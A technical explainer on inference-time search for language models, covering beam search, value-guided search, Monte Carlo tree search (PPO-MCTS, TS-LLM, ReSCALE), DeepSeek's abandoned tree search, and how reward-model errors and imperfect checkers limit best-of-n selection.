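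Suppose that a first step in the counting problem takes 30 tokens and a full solution takes 300. Best-of-4 then generates 1,200 tokens. With the same number of tokens, a program could sample 13 first steps (390 tokens), keep the one with the highest predicted value, and complete it three times (810 tokens). At least one of the 13 first steps is step B 99% of the time. If the value model always ranks B above A, at least one of the three completions is correct 99.4% of the time, compared with 88% for four independent samples. The program may not need a checker to choose the final answer, because at least two of the three completions are correct about 96% of the time and would win a majority vote.

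If the value model wrongly scores A highest, however, all three completions almost always start from A. The probability that at least one is correct is then only 49%, compared with 88% from independent sampling. A wrong choice does more harm when it is made early, because nearly all the completions then share the same opening.

*Beam search* repeats this kind of choice throughout the response. The program keeps $k$ partial solutions, called beams, and samples $b$ continuations of each.

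```
beams = k copies of the prompt
while any beam is unfinished:
    candidates = the finished beams
    for each unfinished beam:
        sample b continuations, each one unit long
        add the b extended beams to candidates
    score every candidate with the value model
    beams = the k candidates with the highest scores
choose a final answer by best-of-k or a vote
```

Beam search originally kept the partial texts with the highest probability under the language model, but likely text can still be wrong. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) compares this version with guided methods on 500 MATH problems, using the small model Phi-3.5-mini and a search budget of 64. Ordinary beam search solved 53.0%, best-of-n with a process reward model solved 65.8%, and beam search guided by the same reward model solved 66.4%. Nearly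 all the improvement came from having a reward model, since using it during the search rather than only at the end added just 0.6 percentage points.

### Tokens, sentences and blocks

The unit in the pseudocode can be a token, a sentence or a longer block of text. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey, describe the trade-off: smaller units allow more flexible guidance, but they create more branches and cost more. For a response of 12,000 tokens with two candidates at each choice, the numbers look like this:

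| Unit | Length in tokens | Choices per response | Candidates to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Sentence | about 30 | 400 | 800 |
| Block | 4,096 | 3 | 6 |

Besides saving compute, longer units can make it easier for the value model to pick the better candidate. Two candidates that differ by one sentence usually have almost the same chance of success, so small errors in the value model can change which one it picks. Suppose its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true values are 0.41 and 0.43, it picks the better candidate only 56% of the time. If longer candidates have diverged and their true values are 0.3 and 0.6, it picks the better one 98% of the time.

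A long unit has the opposite drawback. If a solution goes wrong 200 tokens into a 4,096-token block, the program still generates the rest of the block before it can drop the solution. Dropping it also discards any good opening before the mistake, unless another candidate has the same opening.

Beam search tends to make the surviving solutions alike, whatever the unit. Suppose there are four beams with different openings, and each gets two continuations. If both continuations of one beam score highly, its opening fills two of the four places after one round and can fill all four after the next. The final responses then share their early reasoning, including any mistake in it. This weakens a majority vote, because four responses that share an error will agree without being independent evidence for the answer.

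Diverse verifier tree search preserves variety by dividing the budget among several separate searches. If four searches each compare two continuations of their own beam, four openings always survive to the end. The drawback is that a search with a poor opening can't switch to a better one found by another search.

Shared beginnings can still save a lot of memory on long responses. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed, and branches with the same beginning can share one copy of the results for that part.

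### Value-guided search

Several of the researchers behind Q♯ applied these ideas to long chains of thought. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) guided DeepSeek models that had learned to reason from R1's outputs. Such chains are hard to divide into steps because a single response can contain hundreds of line breaks, many of them in the middle of a thought. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a value model that doesn't need steps.

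They sampled solutions to maths problems from a varied set of policies and cut each solution at four random points. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then completed the solution once from each cut, producing a dataset of 2.5 million reasoning traces. Math-Shepherd's eight continuations per step gave less noisy labels, but one continuation per cut covers many more partial solutions for the same computation.

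Each continuation was labeled correct, wrong or unfinished, with "unfinished" meaning that it reached the length limit without an answer. The value model, which also had 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict the probability of each label, and the probability of "correct" served as the value. Wang and colleagues removed problems that had no correct continuation.

The search used blocks of 4,096 tokens. Wang and colleagues use "beam width" for the number of continuations sampled from each beam ($b$ in the pseudocode), and they set it to 2. With a budget of 256, the search therefore kept 128 partial solutions and sampled two continuations of each. Responses were limited to 16,384 tokens, so the value model selected among continuations at most four times. It then scored the finished responses for a weighted vote.

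The table gives average accuracy on four competitions: AIME 2024 and 2025, and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) in the same two years.

| Policy | Budget | One response | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 256 | 19.4% | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 128 | 38.2% | 50.5% | not given | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 64 | 49.8% | 59.6% | not given | 61.0% |

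For the smallest policy, value-guided search scored 6.0 points higher than majority voting. Using the value model only to weight votes among finished responses accounts for 3.5 of those points, and using it to choose among partial solutions added the other 2.5. At least one of the 256 independent responses was correct for 63.9% of problems, so value-guided search still missed many problems that the policy could solve.

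Other experiments help explain the 2.5-point gain. When Wang and colleagues chose blocks at random but kept the same final vote, accuracy fell, so the value model's choices contributed to the gain. When they replaced the final weighted vote with best-of-n, the benefit of search disappeared. This may be because repeated selection by the value model fills the final set with responses it scores highly, including some that it overrates. Best-of-n would then return the most overrated one, while a vote depends less on any single score.

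Wang and colleagues also varied the block size on AIME 2024, from 16 to 16,384 tokens, and 4,096 worked best at all three budgets they tested. Accuracy declined with shorter blocks, as we would expect if the value model can detect large differences between solutions but not small ones. Dividing the budget among separate searches also helped, especially when the budget was large.

Some of the improvement may have come from avoiding responses that would reach the token limit, rather than from better reasoning. Up to half of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's ordinary responses reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, often without an answer. The value model had learned to recognise responses that were likely to end this way, and the average length fell from 12,793 tokens to 11,219 when it guided the search.

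### Why the gain shrank

Value-guided search beat majority voting by 5.9 points with the 7-billion-parameter policy but by only 1.4 with the 14-billion one. On AIME 2025, majority voting with the largest policy scored 67.0% and value-guided search scored 59.6%. The search scored higher on the other three competitions, by 1 to about 6 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's responses were too unlike the value model's training data. A partial solution's value depends on the policy that completes it, so the value model may have underrated partial solutions that only the stronger policy could finish, or favoured simple approaches that only the weaker policy needed. They propose training a new value model on the stronger policy's responses.

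The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the budget also fell from 256 to 64 as the policies grew. Each competition also has only about 30 problems, so a 1.4-point difference in the overall average amounts to fewer than two problems, and the 7.4-point loss on AIME 2025 amounts to about two. The result for the 7-billion-parameter policy is better evidence that a value model can guide a policy somewhat stronger than the one it learned from.

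A better policy can also matter more than search. With one response per problem, OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 69.8% on the same competitions, more than any of the guided models.

### Tests with other models

In experiments by Cinquin and colleagues, beam search did not improve on best-of-8. They kept four partial solutions and sampled six next steps from each, which required many more tokens. Average accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 72.7% for best-of-8, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When they kept only one partial solution and sampled 20 next steps, accuracy was 71.2%.

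They attribute this to the reward model's scores becoming less reliable further from the end of a solution. The correlation between the scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-n uses only the more reliable late scores, while beam search must first choose steps using the less reliable early ones. Correlations were also lower on problems unlike those in the reward model's training data. Some decline is unavoidable, since even a perfect value model can't predict with certainty how an unfinished solution will turn out. But the failure to benefit from more candidates suggests that the scores also did a poor job of identifying the better next step.

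In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that beam search guided by process reward models also did not consistently beat unguided methods on long chains of thought. The expected quality of the steps either fell throughout the search or rose and then fell. They propose stopping the search when the reward model's scores indicate that quality has peaked.

In the 2026 comparison with Phi-3.5-mini, results for other models were similarly mixed. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a budget of 64 on GSM8K, guided beam search scored 87.5%, while a variant of best-of-n scored 88.8%. Adding a penalty to the reward model's scores during the search raised Phi-3.5-mini's result on the MATH problems from 66.4% to 70.2%. The penalised search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons, so the step scores can contain useful information even when ordinary beam search does poorly.

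*Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (2026) tested a value model's rankings directly, and its results support the same conclusion. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual quality of candidate continuations was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. The test used only 35 problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.43. Choosing the top-ranked candidate gave a gain of 0.039, though a signal this weak can help on average and still be wrong about many individual choices.

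Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*. Their method, Gambit, keeps a fixed number of responses in progress and, at regular intervals, replaces the lowest-scoring ones with new branches from the highest-scoring ones. A small network computes a score from the policy's internal activations at the end of each paragraph, and a response's score is the average over its paragraphs so far. Since early scores are noisy, Gambit only branches from responses that have reached a minimum length. It selects the final answer by weighted vote.

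Continuing from a good beginning can greatly raise the success rate. On one hard AIME 2025 problem, only 6.2% of independent responses were correct. Yang and colleagues paused 64 responses midway and generated 64 continuations from the highest-scoring one, and 87.5% of those continuations were correct. On another problem, the same procedure raised the success rate from 1.6% to 39.1%. These are selected examples, and Yang and colleagues warn that committing to one beginning can also produce confident wrong answers.

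A version of this problem arose in Gambit when memory ran short and the program had to stop some responses early. If the search refilled their places immediately from its one or two best candidates, those candidates' descendants soon took over the group and accuracy fell. Gambit therefore keeps counting the stopped responses as part of the group until they rank low enough to be dropped, which limits how many new branches it creates at once.

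On the same hardware, Gambit scored up to 6.7 points higher on HMMT 2024 and 3.3 points higher on AIME 2025 than methods that drop weak responses without replacing them. Each competition has 30 problems, so these gains amount to two problems and one problem. Gambit also used up to 68.5% fewer tokens than independent sampling. This reduction matters because generating 512 responses to a single AIME problem with Qwen3-8B took several hours on one Nvidia B300 chip. But Qwen3-8B is a small model by 2026 standards, and the same scorers may not work as well on much stronger models, since Wang and colleagues' gains dropped at 14 billion parameters.

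## Monte Carlo tree search with a value model

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every branch it has tried, so unlike beam search, it can return to a partial solution it had set aside if the others turn out badly. It adds to the tree a little at a time, uses each new estimate to revise the earlier ones, and spends most of its computation on the branches that currently look best. The method became famous through the Go program AlphaGo, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists AlphaProof and rStar among the systems that have since adapted it for language models.

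### The four stages

Each node in the tree is a partial solution, and each branch is a possible next token or step. For each branch, the program stores the number of times it has followed it and the average of the value estimates made at or below it. One *simulation* consists of four stages:

1. **Select.** Starting from the text so far, the program follows the branch with the highest score at each node until it reaches a node it hasn't explored.
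2. **Expand.** The policy proposes continuations of that node, such as its 50 most likely tokens or six sampled sentences, and the program adds them as new branches.
3. **Evaluate.** The value model predicts the expected reward from that node. If the response is already finished, the program uses the reward itself or a reward model's score.
4. **Back up.** The program includes this number in the average of every branch on the path back to the start, and adds one to each visit count.

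In the classic version of the third stage, the search completes the solution with a random rollout and scores the result, which is where the name "Monte Carlo" comes from. A value model replaces the rollout with a single prediction, which saves a lot of computation but introduces the model's own errors.

The usual selection rule, known as PUCT, gives action $a$ at node $s$ the score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

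Here $Q(s,a)$ is the branch's average value, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has followed this branch. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is larger for branches with a high probability under the policy and shrinks as the program visits the branch more often. It also grows slowly while the program visits other branches, so the program eventually returns to a neglected branch. The constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration relative to value.

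After a fixed number of simulations, the program chooses the next token or step by either taking the most visited branch or sampling in proportion to the visit counts, sometimes after raising them to a power. It then starts a new search from there and can reuse the part of the tree below the chosen branch.

### Three simulations on the counting problem

Suppose the search must choose between step A (count the 7s in each position) and step B (count the numbers without a 7). The policy gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the value model correctly predicts 0.41 at the prompt, 0.20 after A and 0.90 after B. Let $c = 1$, and let both branches start with the prompt's value of 0.41. The prompt counts as visited once because the program evaluates it before the first simulation.

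| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Branch followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 + 0.70 = 1.11 | 0.41 + 0.30 = 0.71 | A |
| 2 | 0.20 + 0.49 = 0.69 | 0.41 + 0.42 = 0.83 | B |
| 3 | 0.20 + 0.61 = 0.81 | 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16 | B |

The first simulation goes to A, which the policy prefers, but A's value is only 0.20. The second goes to B, whose value is 0.90, and the third returns to B and evaluates a step beyond it. B now has two visits and A has one, so sampling in proportion to visits would choose B two thirds of the time, compared with 30% under the policy alone. Taking the most visited branch would always choose B.

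If B's average stayed at 0.90, the fourth and fifth simulations would also follow B. By the sixth, A's bonus would have grown to 0.86, giving A a score of 1.06 against B's 1.05. The program would then look further along the solutions that begin with A, in case the first estimate was too low.

### PPO-MCTS: reusing the critic

PPO trains a value model alongside the policy, but developers usually discard it after training. In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed PPO-MCTS, which keeps the value model and uses it to guide a token-by-token tree search. The value model suits this task better than most evaluators because it was trained to score unfinished text and predicts outcomes for the same policy that writes the continuations.

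Standard tree search assumes that the only reward comes at the end. The value of choosing a token is then just the value of the text that includes it. In PPO, however, each token also has a KL penalty for departing from the reference policy. The critic's prediction after a token covers only the penalties still to come, so it leaves out the penalty for the token itself. Liu and colleagues therefore compute

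$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \bar{V}(s'),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the (negative) reward from the token's penalty, $\bar{V}(s')$ is the average value of the text after the token, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The penalty can change which token has the higher $Q$. Suppose the average value is 0.60 after one token and 0.55 after another, with no discounting, and PPO has doubled the first token's probability and left the second one's unchanged. With $\beta = 0.15$, the value used in two of the experiments, the first token's penalty is about 0.10. This lowers its $Q$ to about 0.50, below the second token's 0.55. If the reference policy isn't available at inference time, the program can omit the penalty, but Liu and colleagues warn that this increases the risk of exploiting the reward.

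Standard search starts untried branches at a value of zero, which can delay exploring them. Their second change fixes this by starting each new branch at its parent's value, as in the table above. In the counting problem, if B started at zero, the search would not visit it until the fourth simulation, because A has a value of 0.20. PPO's values can be far larger, partly because some implementations rescale the rewards. If A had a value of 10, the program would need more than 1,100 simulations before it tried B. In early experiments, the search often did little more than greedy decoding for this reason.

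The third change is that the program doesn't expand a node after the end-of-sequence token, because the critic's predictions there would be meaningless, but it still counts the visit.

### Results on short texts

The main test was to continue a prompt with text of the opposite sentiment. For the prompt "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...", the PPO policy's most likely next word was "bad", which led to a negative continuation, while the search chose "person" and produced a positive one. The table shows how often the continuations had the desired sentiment.

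| Method | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy, ordinary sampling | 52.4% | 65.3% |
| Best of 50 samples, chosen by the critic | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| PPO policy trained for 500 steps instead of 100 | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| Critic used for one token at a time, no tree | 62.5% | not tested |
| Tree search with the reward model instead of the critic | 81.0% | not tested |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 91.1% |

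PPO-MCTS improved on ordinary sampling by 34 and 26 points. It also beat longer PPO training, and both the tree and the critic contributed to the gain. Human raters also judged that its texts had the desired sentiment more often, by 22 and 18 points. However, when the target was negative, they more often preferred the ordinary PPO texts for fluency (44% to 34%) and relevance to the prompt (50% to 30%).

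The comparison with best-of-50 is limited by its use of the critic to choose among finished texts. At a success rate of 52%, most sets of 50 samples probably contained a text with the right sentiment, but the critic didn't select it. PPO doesn't train the critic to match the reward on finished texts, so its scores for them may have been inaccurate. A reward model trained on complete texts might have done much better.

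Results on the other three tasks were mixed. When the aim was to avoid toxic text, the search reduced the average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations from 0.188 to 0.124, while best-of-20 reduced it only to 0.178. In another task, the policy wrote background knowledge that raised a second model's accuracy on common-sense questions by 3.62 points with ordinary sampling and 4.04 points with the search. For a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless, the search raised the average reward only from 1.718 to 1.753, though human raters preferred the search's responses by a margin of 5 points.

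These tasks differ greatly from mathematical reasoning. Texts in the sentiment and toxicity experiments had at most 20 tokens, and chatbot responses at most 256. A single word can decide the sentiment of a short text, so the critic's estimates differ widely between neighbouring options, whereas most tokens in a long solution barely change its chance of success. The search ran 50 simulations per token in the sentiment task, making it about 100 times slower than ordinary sampling before any savings from reusing the tree. At that rate, a 10,000-token chain of thought would require 500,000 simulations.

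### TS-LLM: wider and deeper trees

Searching over sentences makes the tree much shallower than searching over tokens. Feng and colleagues compared the two in TS-LLM, a system modelled on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. They fine-tuned a policy on example solutions and sampled more solutions from it. They then used the outcomes of these samples to train a value model for partial solutions and a reward model for finished ones.

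Earlier tree-search methods had prompted a language model to judge its own partial solutions. The trained value model judged partial solutions far better, even though it was based on the fairly small Llama 2 7B. In Game24, where the task is to combine four numbers to make 24, a simple search solved 64.8% of problems with the trained model's values, 21.0% with GPT-3.5's judgements and 9.2% with an untrained Llama's.

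Feng and colleagues tested two forms of MCTS with a value model. MCTS-α runs some simulations, commits to a step and never returns to an earlier one. MCTS-Rollout starts every simulation from the original prompt, so it can revise the first step even late in the search. The team used Llama 2 7B for the first three tasks below and a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 for the other two. The numbers are percentages, except in the preference task, where they are scores from a reward function.

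| Task | Unit, width and depth of tree | Greedy decoding | Highest-valued step | Sampling with reward model | MCTS-α | MCTS-Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | sentence, 6, 8 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 52.3 | 51.9 | 47.8 |
| Game24 | sentence, 20, 4 | 12.7 | 64.8 | 50.6 | 63.3 | 71.3 |
| Logical deduction | sentence, 6, 15 | 48.8 | 94.4 | 83.2 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Preference task | token, 50, 64 | 0.32 | −1.30 | 1.52 | 2.22 | 1.93 |
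| Chess endgames | sentence, 5, 50 | 58.1 | 67.8 | 73.8 | 96.9 | 98.8 |

The fairest comparison is with sampling, because Feng and colleagues gave it about as much computation as the tree searches. This method generates several responses and uses the reward model to weight a vote or, in the last two tasks, to pick the best one. On GSM8K, sampling matched MCTS-α and beat MCTS-Rollout, which also generated about seven times as many tokens. Tree search did much better on the other tasks.

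The column for the highest-valued step shows when tree search is useful. This method takes the step with the highest estimated value each time and never revises its estimates. In GSM8K and Game24, where the tree is at most eight steps deep, it did about as well as MCTS-α. In the preference task, it did worse than greedy decoding, which uses no value model. Picking the highest of 50 noisy estimates tends to select a token whose value is overestimated, and the method did this up to 64 times in a row. MCTS can avoid some of these mistakes by looking ahead and averaging before it chooses a token.

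A search can only choose steps that are in the tree. A sentence with a probability of 1% has a 6% chance of appearing among six samples and a 39% chance among 50. In Game24, increasing the tree's width from 6 to 50 raised MCTS-α's accuracy from 41.6% to 74.5%.

### When more simulations make the answer worse

A larger budget should allow a search to correct more of its mistakes. But using the same set-up, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, found that accuracy eventually fell:

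| Benchmark and method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero-style search | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, modified search | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game24, AlphaZero-style search | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game24, modified search | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

They examined the trees behind wrong answers and found that a few branches had received most of the visits. The search makes its final choice by visit count, so better branches with few visits were unlikely to be chosen.

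ReSCALE, a modified version of the search, uses *sequential halving* at the top of the tree. With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, for example, it runs one simulation on each candidate and drops the worse half. It then runs two on each of the remaining four, drops two more, and runs four on each of the last two. Every candidate gets at least one simulation, and most of the simulations go to comparing the strongest candidates. ReSCALE also adds random noise to the policy's log-probabilities so that the initial candidates vary. In a separate test on GSM8K, its accuracy was 60.1%, which fell by 4.7 points without sequential halving and by 1.7 points without the noise.

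Both searches used the same policy and value model, so the selection rule caused at least part of the decline at large budgets. Even with its better selection rule, ReSCALE gained only half a point on GSM8K when its budget rose from about 7,000 to about 17,000 tokens per problem.

### Training on what the search finds

Search can also provide training data. If it finds better solutions than the policy usually writes, developers can train the policy to imitate them, train the value model on the new outcomes, and search again with both. AlphaZero improved through this kind of loop, and Feng and colleagues tried one round of it with TS-LLM.

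MCTS-α was run on the training problems, and the policy was fine-tuned on the successful solutions. The value and reward models were retrained on all the solutions, including the failed ones. On GSM8K, the new policy's accuracy with greedy decoding rose from 41.4% to 47.9%. Accuracy with tree search rose from 51.9% to 56.5%, and updating only the policy or only the value and reward models gave a smaller gain.

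But most of the policy's improvement didn't require tree search. Sampling 100 ordinary solutions per problem and training on the correct ones raised greedy accuracy to 47.5%, 0.4 points below the tree-trained policy. In the preference task, the tree-trained policy scored 1.87, compared with 1.16 for the sampling method and 2.53 for PPO. PPO had many rounds of updates and TS-LLM had one, so more rounds of TS-LLM might have closed the gap.

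### DeepSeek's abandoned tree search

DeepSeek tried to run such a loop while developing R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers prompted the model to tag the steps in its reasoning so that the search could branch between them. A value model trained in advance guided MCTS to answers for a set of problems. DeepSeek then trained both the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the process, but had trouble getting it to improve the model at scale.

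The first reason DeepSeek gives is the size of the search space. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, thousands of times in a row. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could extend each node, but says that the model could then get stuck in local optima. The training loop may make this worse, because a good but unusual step that isn't among the sampled branches won't appear in the training data, and training on the other branches can make it rarer still.

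The second reason is the value model, which influences every step of the search, so its errors also affect the solutions used for training. AlphaGo's success depended on a value model that kept improving. DeepSeek found this hard to reproduce because a value model that can make fine distinctions between partial solutions is difficult to train. The VinePPO experiments support this explanation, since for most of training PPO's critic was little better than chance at picking the best next step.

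*DeepSeek-R1* gives no figures for the failed experiments, so we can't tell which problem mattered more or how large the trees were. It says the failure doesn't prove the approach can't work, and that MCTS with a pretrained value model can improve answers at inference time. But some benchmarks may leave little room for improvement. On AIME 2024, R1 solved 79.8% of problems with one response and 86.7% with a majority vote, and at least one of 64 responses was correct for 90.0%. Perfect selection among those responses would beat the vote by about one of the competition's 30 problems. A tree search could also find solutions that none of the 64 responses contained, but DeepSeek reports no such test.

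### Later successes

In their survey of tree search, Wei and colleagues list several loops that train on search results, including ReST-MCTS* and rStar-Math (2025). They say tree search is most effective when a program can reliably check the final answer, as in maths and coding, and that papers on such methods often report gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding. But greedy decoding is a weak baseline. TS-LLM beat it by more than 10 points on GSM8K and still did no better than sampling with the same budget.

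Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* that visit counts are part of the problem. Standard search treats every wording of a step as a separate branch. If four sampled first steps are different wordings of step A and one is step B, each version of A gets its own exploration bonus, and the search uses much of its budget repeating the same idea. For a simplified search problem, they prove that if every inferior option comes in $m$ equivalent forms, exploration takes $m$ times as much effort in the long run.

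Their remedy replaces the visit count with an estimate of how familiar the reasoning is. A small network takes the policy's internal activations as input and learns to predict a random list of +1s and −1s, with a new list for each visit. After one visit to similar activations, it can reproduce the list, so its squared outputs average 1. After $n$ visits, its best prediction is the average of $n$ random lists, and the expected square falls to $1/n$. The mean squared output therefore gives an estimate of $n$, and different wordings with similar activations share a count.

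The models were tested on maths competition problems and could call tools. The table shows average accuracy on five competitions. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, doesn't use a tree.

| Training | Search at inference | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | none | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| DAPO | standard MCTS | 27.5% | 59.7% |
| Standard MCTS | none | 22.3% | 53.3% |
| Standard MCTS | standard MCTS | 27.8% | 62.1% |
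| MCTS with learned counts | none | 24.3% | 54.0% |
| MCTS with learned counts | standard MCTS | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| MCTS with learned counts | MCTS with learned counts | 32.8% | 66.5% |

Search at inference helped every model trained with reinforcement learning. With the policy held fixed, learned counts added another 3.8 points for the larger model and 2.7 for the smaller one. The gain over no search is harder to interpret because the program rewards solutions whose final answer agrees with the majority. Part of that gain may come from majority voting alone, which Zhang and colleagues don't test separately in these results. Search lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 30.5% to 27.4% when the model had been trained only with supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because its most common answers were too often wrong.

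Training with the search added much less. Without search at inference, standard MCTS training beat DAPO by 0.7 and 1.3 points. Learned counts raised the advantage to 2.6 and 2.0 points, but versions of DAPO that encourage more varied responses came within 0.4 points of these results without building a tree. This is consistent with DeepSeek's finding that search is more useful for improving answers than for improving the model.

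These experiments also took the values in the tree from the outcomes of finished solutions, without a learned value model, the component that DeepSeek had found hardest to train. They therefore don't show that a value model can score partial solutions accurately enough for repeated self-improvement. The models were also far smaller than R1, with at most 7 billion parameters.

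## What happens when the reward or value model is wrong

Suppose the value model in the counting problem mistakenly rates step A at 0.95 and correctly rates step B at 0.90. A search that keeps the higher-rated first step always starts with A. The policy completes solutions from A correctly 20% of the time, so search lowers the success rate from 41% to 20%. If the value model had rated A accurately, the same search would have chosen B and succeeded 90% of the time.

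Large errors do no harm here unless they change the ranking of the steps. A rating of 0.85 for step A would be more than four times its true value, but the search would still choose B. Tree search might recover from the rating of 0.95 if it looks further along the solutions that begin with A and the value model rates those later steps more accurately.

### Why the highest score is often too high

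Suppose a search chooses among 50 steps that all have a true value of 0.50, and the value model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model's predictions are right on average, but the highest of the 50 will typically be about 0.72. With only four steps, it would be about 0.60. The more candidates a search compares, the more the highest score tends to overestimate the true value of the chosen step. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

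When the candidates do differ in quality, part of a high score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. If the score $s$ is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

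If the noise in the score has the same variance as the true reward, a response that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. A higher score still means a higher expected reward, so with this kind of noise, selecting by score still helps on average, but less than it would without the noise.

The true reward falls only if the reward model's errors are worse among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose the reward model scores correct solutions to the counting problem at 0.9 and wrong ones at 0.3, except that one response in a thousand contains a wrong argument that it scores at 0.99. Best-of-$n$ returns a correct answer only if the samples include a correct response and none of the overrated ones, which has probability $0.999^n - 0.589^n$.

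| Samples | 1 | 4 | 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 41% | 88% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 1% |

The reward model's errors don't change with the number of candidates $n$, but its worst mistake hardly ever appears among the candidates when $n$ is small and nearly always does when $n$ is large. Raising an imperfect score past the point where true quality stops improving is called *overoptimisation*, or reward hacking.

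### The false-positive ceiling

A checker that only accepts or rejects answers has a limit that is easy to calculate. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, and the policy is correct with probability $p$. Each attempt is then correct and accepted with probability $p$, and wrong but accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

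$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}.$$

With $f = 0.1$, a tenth of wrong answers pass. If the policy solves the problem in 41% of attempts, about 87% of accepted answers are right. If it solves the problem in only 1% of attempts, about 9% of accepted answers are right, because wrong answers outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1.

Sampling until an attempt passes doesn't change these proportions, since every attempt has the same $p$ and $f$. For at most $n$ attempts, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact success rate as the ceiling above multiplied by $1-(1-s)^n$, the probability that at least one attempt passes. Here $s = p + f(1-p)$ is the probability that a single attempt passes.

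| Attempts | $p = 41\%$: at least one correct | $p = 41\%$: returned answer correct | $p = 1\%$: at least one correct | $p = 1\%$: returned answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 88% | 80% | 4% | 3% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 87% | 15% | 8% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 87% | 47% | 9% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 87% | over 99.9% | 9% |

For 90% of accepted answers to the harder problem to be right, the checker would have to reduce $f$ to about 0.1%. Hard problems therefore need a much stricter checker than easy ones, and they are also where extra samples can help most.

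Rejecting correct answers also does harm, especially when there are few attempts. In Iyengar's example from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, a coding agent solved 32.5% of problems with one attempt at each. When the agent submitted only solutions that a language-model verifier scored at least 0.5, this fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct solutions and the agent had no second attempt.

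When a program returns the highest-scoring answer, the limit on its accuracy depends on how often answers at the very top of the score range are correct. This can be better or worse than accepting every answer above a threshold. In Iyengar's comparison, selecting answers by a score that combines many verifiers reached 86–93% on MATH-500, while using language-model judges reached about 81%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the combined score reached only about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single call to a judge.

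### Unit tests as imperfect checkers

In programming, researchers can measure false positives by checking accepted solutions with a larger set of tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) did this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the checker and treated much more extensive ones as the truth. One program that was meant to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

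Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Even with unlimited samples filtered by those tests, several of these models would have been less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered cases where a wrong program does more harm than a correct one does good. If the harm is four times the benefit, returning a solution is worthwhile only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct. At that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they show, even when computation was free. Easy tasks get a passing solution within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong.

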